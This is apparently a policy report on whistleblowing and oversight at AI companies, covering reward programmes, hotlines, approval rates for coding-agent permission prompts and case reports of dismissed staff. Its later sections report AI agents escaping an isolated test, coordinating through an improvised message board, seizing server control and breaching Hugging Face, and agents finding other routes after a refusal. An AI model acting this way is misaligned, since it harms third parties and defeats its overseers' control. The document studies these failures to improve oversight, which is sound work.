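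Dismissal was less common than the 50% chance assumed for the tester in the waterworks example, but many whistleblowers who kept their jobs still suffered harassment or a stalled career. At least two thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which was usually soon enough to matter because the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases. Where its end date is known, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. This timing is less encouraging for AI, because a tester who takes a month to decide will miss a release that is a week away.

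The sample's bias towards famous cases distorts some of these figures more than others. An employee whose first internal warning solves the problem has no reason to call a newspaper and will probably never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the sample probably exaggerates how often people report outside their organisation. Beri and Baker still trust the general shift towards external reporting, because an earlier study without this bias also found it. They have less confidence in the finding that 13% sought anonymity, since anonymous sources rarely become famous. All four people who sought anonymity had it at first, but two later lost it.

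The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded, so the high share with a moral motive does not show that moral concern leads people to report. Colleagues who stayed silent may have cared just as much but been more afraid or had a mortgage to pay. Beri and Baker looked for information about them but found too little to publish.

Beri and Baker recommend rewards of 10% to 30% of the sanction, or more, although money rarely seemed to matter to the 30 people in their cases. It may have been the only motive for one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Their main reason for recommending rewards anyway is that only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the cases provide little evidence of how people respond to a reward. The recommendation is therefore based mostly on economic models, experiments and the SEC's record.

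### The SEC's reward programme

The SEC bases its rewards on how much money it collects, and pays them only to people whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. It received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two people had sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the year before. Tips from everyone else therefore rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000, while the total rose by 8%.

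An AI office would also need a quick way to set aside mass submissions, or an urgent warning could wait behind thousands of them. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. At the 2025 volume, that is 540 to 900 tips per person.

The SEC's payments to whistleblowers vary widely from year to year. They fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that they rose to more than $158 million in 2026. The totals depend heavily on a few large cases. One award of about $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 figure. The number of people paid has been steadier, at 47 in 2024, 48 in 2025 and 65 in 2026.

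In 2025 the SEC granted whistleblower awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about 15% of these claimants were successful. Some of those refused had sent information that investigators never saw or used. Decisions on claims are a better guide to a whistleblower's chance of payment than the number of awards divided by the number of tips, because an award often comes years after the tip.

The SEC's rules are also meant to limit the side effects of rewards. A whistleblower who first reports internally may receive a larger share, which gives staff some reason to keep warning their employer. In 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It also barred five people from the programme for repeated frivolous claims.

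Another whistleblower that year identified key witnesses and saved investigators considerable time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money when it made its decision. AI staff would face this problem more often. Even if California paid a whistleblower 30% of the maximum $1 million fine under SB 53, the award would be $300,000, while the tester in the earlier example needed more than $7 million to overcome doubts that anyone would act.

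The SEC (2026) reports that it brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the year to September 2026. Civil penalties made up $343 million of this, and the rest was mostly repayment of unlawful gains. These totals include cases that began without a whistleblower. Beri and Baker credit the whistleblower programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though the SEC might have discovered some of those violations anyway.

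### Complaints of retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects whistleblowers rather than paying them, and its early record was poor. Gitau and colleagues cite a 2010 complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the Act's whistleblower provision. The senators objected that the Department of Labor's narrow reading of the law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them the subsidiary complaints mentioned earlier.

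Even if everyone else had won, fewer than 38% of complainants would have succeeded. At that rate, the legal remedy in the earlier example would be worth at most $225,000 to the tester instead of $300,000.

The count does not show how many of the dismissed complaints deserved to succeed. Complaints from subsidiaries should fare better now that Congress has changed the law.

### Who exposes fraud, and what hotline records show

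*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. The economists started from frauds rather than from whistleblowers, which avoids one problem with Beri and Baker's sample. Of the frauds that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, auditors about 10% and the SEC about 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed a sizeable share.

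Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% in industries where they could not sue for a reward. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers, and many health-care frauds involve government insurance. This is stronger evidence for rewards than a laboratory game played for a few dollars, because these employees were risking their careers. But the comparison is not an experiment, and the gap may exist because a hospital clerk who handles false bills can spot fraud more easily than a manufacturer's employee can.

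In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had lost important duties because they reported the fraud. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it leaves out any that employees noticed but nobody exposed.

Hotline records include reports that never reach the news. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports from American listed companies, using data from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less to settle them.

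Although a company with more misconduct has more to report, Stubben and Welch's result suggests that the number of reports depends largely on whether staff know about the hotline and trust it, and that managers use the reports to fix problems early. Well-run companies may also encourage reports while avoiding lawsuits for other reasons, so adding a hotline to a badly run company might achieve little.

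The result matters for AI companies that follow AIWI's advice to publish statistics on internal reports. If a developer with 3,000 staff receives no safety reports in a year, its staff are probably not using the channel, though it may have no problems. If the public treated every report as a scandal, companies would have a reason to discourage reporting. But hotlines also receive complaints about matters such as expenses and harassment, so a large number of reports does not prove that staff would use the hotline to report a dangerous model.

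### Confidential reports of near misses in aviation

Aviation has a system that lets people report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

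The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports. Its analysts may phone the reporter for details, then remove identifying information before adding the report to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them. The programme has received more than two million reports.

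Pilots also get something in return. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the pilot sent the report within ten days
- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years

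This immunity is too narrow for a reckless pilot to rely on, but it gives everyone else a reason to report their mistakes promptly, even those nobody has noticed. A reward for exposing others would not give them that reason, and the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who caused it.

A voluntary reporting system for AI could let engineers report flaws in safety tests they wrote themselves. SB 53's compulsory incident reports mostly concern harm that has already happened, so a voluntary system could add warnings about problems found before anyone uses a model, such as the waterworks result.

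The immunity would need a different design, though, because the FAA can punish individual pilots, whereas AI laws mostly punish companies. A regulator might offer a developer a lower penalty for promptly reporting an unintended breach. The engineer would also need protection from the employer, which the FAA's immunity does not give pilots. Removing names would hide reporters less well than it does in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual test result might identify the team.

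A count of voluntary reports cannot measure how common a problem is. If reports of a particular error double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or a safety campaign may have persuaded more of them to report it.

### How often people approve what AI agents ask to do

The largest records of approval in AI come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, but users could turn the prompts off.

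Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, reports that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the agent's work between receiving an instruction and stopping.

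Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions were not mainly about safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted files.

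Oversight was also less common on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications and could not see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were far more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39%.

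Many requests never reach a person. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that people had not exempted from prompts.

### Safe requests or inattentive approvers

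A high approval rate would be correct if nearly all requests were safe, and most probably are. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February analysis appeared irreversible. The approval rate also depends very little on how many harmful requests people catch. With b, c and w again standing for the share of requests that are harmful, the share of those caught and the share of harmless ones refused, the share approved is

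(1 − b)(1 − w) + b(1 − c)

Suppose 5 in 1,000 requests are harmful and approvers refuse 2.8% of the harmless ones. An approver who catches 90% of harmful requests approves 96.8% of all requests, and one who catches only 13.6% approves 97.1%. Both figures round to 97%, although the second approver lets through more than eight times as many harmful requests.

Measuring how often people catch dangerous requests requires requests already known to be dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

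This is far worse than the result in Skitka's simulator, where students who were told they could check caught 36 in 100 wrong instructions, and it supports the worry that rare errors are easier to miss. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing to lose. Someone whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully. The fall over time may also partly reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50.

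Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which software approves or blocks each action in place of the user. The software blocked 89% of them.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 |

The four counts follow from the totals that Anthropic reports, and they can be used to test the two-approver calculation. If either the software or the tester could have stopped a command, the pair would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), barely more than the software alone. The gain was small because the tester caught so few commands, not because the two made similar mistakes (their errors have a correlation of only about 0.09).

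Anthropic published these results while promoting auto mode. In its earlier, less favourable tests, the software missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that the software might be worse than carefully reviewing every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

Auto mode also did better than manual approval in real sessions, though this evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show the rate of harm in ordinary ones.

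Planted commands measure only whether people catch obvious dangers. Companies could learn more by having experts grade a random sample of approved requests, which would show how many were harmful and which kinds of harm people miss. They could also compare approval rates across risk levels. An attentive person should refuse a request to delete a production database more often than a request to list files, while someone clicking by habit will approve both. It would also help to record how long the person spent on each prompt and whether they opened the details.

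The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay attention when they understand what they are being asked. Plans are written in ordinary language, while the effects of a command can be hard to see. However, people may also reject a plan because they want the software built differently, not because they fear harm.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals which prompts to skip could therefore stop asking about actions that a user approved only out of fatigue. Logs also need to record what an agent does after a refusal, because agents typically look for another way to finish the task. Otherwise, a log may show a harmful action as prevented when it happened by another route.

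*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make the action's effect clear. Some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often automatic approval causes damage.

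It is also unclear who is good at approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission prompts separately, although the same developer now handles both. Little is known about whether people who check an agent's code carefully also check the commands it asks to run, or whether knowing more about security makes them more careful. A company that chooses its best code reviewers to approve an agent's actions is therefore assuming, without much evidence, that they will check commands equally well.

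## Case reports of AI company staff who raised concerns

Hotline and reward records cover thousands of reports but contain little detail about any one of them. A case report follows one person from their first concern to their last day at the company. In most of the cases here, the former employee has said far more in public than the employer, so outsiders know more about the employee's side.

### Timnit Gebru at Google

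In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In a paper, she and colleagues inside and outside the company warned that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text and wrote so fluently that readers might think the models understood what they wrote. In November managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google staff's names from it.

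Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and why, and said that if Google did not tell her, she would agree a date to leave. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minority staff in a message to an internal mailing list. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited that message. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said that the paper ignored relevant work and had gone to internal reviewers a day before the deadline, although they needed two weeks.

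More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff. In February 2021 Google changed how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures. That month it also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

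The paper drew on published research and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, so California's general whistleblower statute would probably not have covered it. Gebru's complaint about discrimination was more likely to be legally protected than her warning about AI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and came to believe that the company was building more powerful models without preparing for the dangers. He told the New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to put more resources into safety, and that Altman agreed but little changed. When he left in April 2024, OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from ever criticising the company. He refused, although that put his equity of about $1.7 million at risk.

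This kind of agreement raises r, the chance of retaliation in the reporting inequality, to close to 1, because the contract takes effect automatically once a former employee speaks in public, whereas an angry manager might not find out who complained. The agreement also hid the evidence by forbidding people who signed it to mention that it existed.

The news site Vox described the agreements in May 2024. Within a week OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or cancel equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, so how much the leadership knew remains in dispute.

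A month later, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed

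Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories called the company reckless without offering many details. The lack of detail makes the letter weak evidence that OpenAI was doing anything dangerous. But the signatories' complaint was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, and a letter from people obeying such agreements would also have few details.

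OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and it published its first whistleblowing policy that October. In July 2024 unnamed whistleblowers had also complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. The SEC was a sensible choice because its rules forbid contracts that stop people from reporting to it, whatever industry they work in. The whistleblowers would have had no equivalent agency for a concern about a model's abilities.

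### Staff who resigned and explained why

Some employees leave before the company has any reason to dismiss them. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future, more capable systems, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had been short of computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years, partly because of tighter limits on what he could publish. Brundage also thought warnings from outside the industry would carry more weight, since people often dismiss those from inside as hype.

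Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 over similar limits. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the economics team risked becoming OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in response that OpenAI was more than a research institution and had to take responsibility for outcomes.

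Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached the largest audience. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, and was worried that AI could escape human control. His letter on X drew more than 100 million views within days, and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. He was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

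Coxon's central warning was a forecast about the technology, and Anthropic's own leaders have voiced similar fears. Journalists often call him a whistleblower, but most whistleblower laws would give such a forecast little protection. His warning still reached more lawmakers than any hotline report could, although talks on a federal safety bill had stalled by the end of the month.

### An executive who opposed a product launch

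The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in early January. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. She told colleagues that the feature could harm users, that OpenAI's defences against child-exploitation material were too weak, and that the company could not reliably keep teenagers out of adult mode.

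OpenAI's stated reason was that Beiermeister had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. In March it postponed adult mode, saying other work took priority.

No outsider can tell from this whether OpenAI punished Beiermeister for her opposition. A court could examine the personnel file and question the male colleague, but the case might never reach that stage. An erotic chatbot for adults is legal, and its risks fall far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic. California's whistleblower statutes would give her no claim, whatever the company's motive, unless she had reported a specific breach, such as a violation of child-protection law.

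### Two warnings about monitoring

The case closest to the waterworks example involves two OpenAI employees who remain anonymous. They told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the software company Hugging Face. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress, which cites the New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered their earlier questions on 31 August.

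If the account is right, the internal channel worked, because the employees recognised a danger and reached executives with the power to act, who apparently understood the message. But the employees could not delay testing. A rule that no test could start without approved monitoring might have helped them, but protection from retaliation or a faster acknowledgement would not have.

Better monitoring might also have prevented the breach. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers built those monitors knowing what had gone wrong, so the replay probably makes the monitors look more effective than they are.

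### A thousand signatures

After the breach, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The letter is collective speech rather than whistleblowing, because its signatories gave an opinion about the whole industry that did not require inside knowledge. An official reading it would learn that many insiders were worried, but not which model to inspect.

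Signatories to a petition are safer than a lone whistleblower because a company can replace one tester more easily than hundreds of engineers whom its competitors would quickly hire. American labour law also protects employees who act together over their working conditions, though a court might decide that the pace of AI development isn't a working condition. Each person risks little by signing a petition, so a signature is weaker evidence of strong concern than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement.

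The letter may have had some influence on Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. It called for "pacing", a word Dario Amodei used in the title of his November announcement of the delay. Other pressures on Anthropic that autumn, including Coxon's resignation, could equally explain the decision.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, according to a letter she later wrote with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three around 1 October. The company had allowed two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine internal records of the breach, and Korbak was their technical contact.

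The three researchers had argued inside OpenAI for keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff then called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

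OpenAI reportedly found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, that used disappearing messages. It suspected the three of passing him details of model designs. The company had another reason to worry about leaks, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave them. The table draws on their posts and joint letter, as reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). The last is an opinion article that AIWI's founder wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

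| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, IT staff had not removed it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

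On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the Astra article. In a passage quoted by Koch and his co-authors, they said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, honour its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, and preserve open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or greatly reduce evaluators' access.

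OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

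The company has not said publicly which documents or messages broke which rule. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to imply that this work was part of the problem.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked the company to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, and to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The deadline was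 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI replied.

### A leak or part of the job

OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood to investigate the breach, whereas an ordinary leak goes to someone the company never agreed to talk to. They could not have investigated without confidential information, so the fact that staff gave them information does not by itself prove wrongdoing. The dispute is about whether each item fell within what OpenAI had agreed to share, and whether a private Signal chat was an acceptable way to share it.

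The Astra technique shows why the boundary is hard to draw. A competitor would like to know how OpenAI improved the model's performance, and an evaluator needs much the same information to judge whether people can still monitor the model. That detail can reasonably be a trade secret to the company and the most important fact in the evaluation to a safety researcher.

Disappearing messages make the case harder to settle because they destroy the record that could have cleared the three or proved OpenAI right. Many people who handle sensitive material use them so that a stolen phone reveals less. If the company saw only that the setting was on, it learned only that the chats were private.

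Both explanations could be true. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI usually ignores, and managers may have enforced it because they found the three troublesome. The contributing-factor test is meant for such mixed motives, but it applies only to protected reports, and neither California's statutes nor the federal bill would protect a report to an outside evaluator such as METR. The three would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI acted partly because of warnings they had given their superiors, provided those warnings concerned a breach of law or a danger serious enough for SB 53 to cover.

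In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had earlier warned the board about weak security, and he believed this warning was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it had led to his dismissal.

A company can reduce the risk of such disputes by requiring approval for disclosures. Before an evaluation starts, it can write down which records the technical contact may share, which messaging system to use and who decides doubtful cases. The contact can then ask about a doubtful item before sharing it, and both sides can refer to the document afterwards. The rule should not let executives veto every conversation, or the evaluators will hear only what the company wants them to.

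Koch and his co-authors see the dismissals as evidence against letting AI companies police themselves. They point out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea on 12 September, and that OpenAI had signed the White House accord, with its commitment to outside auditors, two days before the dismissals. All three have campaigned for or worked with AI whistleblowers, and their argument assumes that the researchers' account is broadly right. Part of it holds even if OpenAI had good grounds, because outside evaluation under a voluntary accord relies on employees whom the company can dismiss without publishing its reasons.

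The effect on colleagues also does not depend on who is right. Staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conduct to avoid, so the safest choice is to say less to evaluators. In the earlier worked example, raising the perceived chance of retaliation from 0.1 to 0.5 was enough to keep the tester silent. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details from the public, but it could let an independent reviewer examine the file and report whether the evidence supports the decision.

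### What a handful of cases can establish

AIWI reviewed six named cases of AI insiders who raised concerns. It found that they had tried internal channels first, and that the company made some change in each case. By contrast, half of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report outside the organisation. AI staff may be more loyal, or may have no regulator to turn to. "Some change" is a low standard, since an apology or a new procedure would count as well as a reversed decision.

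Case reports are most useful for showing how one event leads to another. OpenAI used its exit agreements until Vox described them, then dropped the main terms within a week. Publicity is by far the most likely cause, because there was little time for anything else to intervene. The link between Beiermeister's dismissal and the delayed launch is much weaker, because they were two months apart and the company's other priorities may also explain the delay. A single well-documented case can also prove that something is possible, such as executives hearing a clear warning and carrying on.

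Case reports don't show how often companies retaliate against staff who raise concerns, because the press reports dismissals but not problems that a manager quietly fixes. The numbers below are illustrative, and in both columns the public hears of the same ten cases.

| | Retaliation is rare | Retaliation is common |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that staff raise | 200 | 200 |
| Concerns that lead to retaliation | 10 | 60 |
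| Of these, cases that become public | 8 | 8 |
| Concerns that do not | 190 | 140 |
| Of these, cases that become public | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliation rate among public cases | 80% | 80% |
| True retaliation rate | 5% | 30% |

In both columns, a newspaper reader would see retaliation in eight out of ten cases. The second column could arise if most people who suffered retaliation signed a settlement that kept them quiet, or suffered something too subtle to interest a reporter, such as a missed promotion. Counting additional famous cases would not show which column is correct, because the missing information is about unpublished cases.

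Company statistics like those AIWI asks for would fill part of the gap. An anonymous survey could add people who considered reporting but decided against it. Neither would count a problem that a tester mentions informally and an engineer fixes the same day, because nobody files a report and the tester may not remember it as a concern.

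## Case reports of approval and training that failed or held

A decision to take a risky step usually leaves more evidence than a quiet fix, and investigators can ask who had to approve it, what they knew and whether they could have refused. The answers differ sharply across a chatbot test in India, a breach at the software company Hugging Face, a restricted model release and Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme.

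### The Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. That year Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 account in the New Yorker, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

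Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who refused to sign its exit agreement, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. It then corrected itself and confirmed that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Microsoft had little reason to admit this falsely, so the central fact is fairly certain.

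Microsoft ran the search engine, so it could start the test without following the approval rule. The safety board had nothing to withhold, unlike an officer in a missile crew, who can withhold a key if they disagree. If the model had been locked until both companies recorded their approval, OpenAI's objection would have stopped the test.

Users in India also gave a warning. Futurism reports that by late November 2022, more than two months before the chatbot's Western launch, some were describing its odd behaviour on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum. Similar behaviour made headlines in February 2023, when the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine, according to Fortune (2023). It is unclear whether the November complaints came from people using the early GPT-4.

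Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour like this, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Semafor reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it. Smith may have been right about the February launch, but a review at that point could not have protected the people in the earlier test.

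### OpenAI's tests and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without some safeguards from its products and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

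OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. The dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
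| 5–6 July | A second alert revealed that agents had administrator control of an internal server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and added restrictions |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running | Resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
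| 21 July | OpenAI's agents were responsible | Told the public |

Hugging Face discovered the breach on its own and learned who was behind it a week after the attack ended. OpenAI shut down most of the models involved by 23 July and found one more copy still running on 29 July.

It is unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test on 27 June on their own authority, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing such work and approving its return, which suggests those rights were uncertain.

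Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that neither its existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to those leaders during the repairs of 5 and 6 July. The leaders may have thought they were only restarting a test on a repaired server, when they were also restarting agents that had learned to work together against the rules.

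Better training might have helped here. Security responders learn to look for intruders, but these agents were supposed to be hacking something, so what would normally look like an attack had an innocent explanation. A specialist in AI alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, would probably have worried more about agents cooperating without permission. OpenAI has since concluded that such incidents can require alignment, safety and security specialists to work together.

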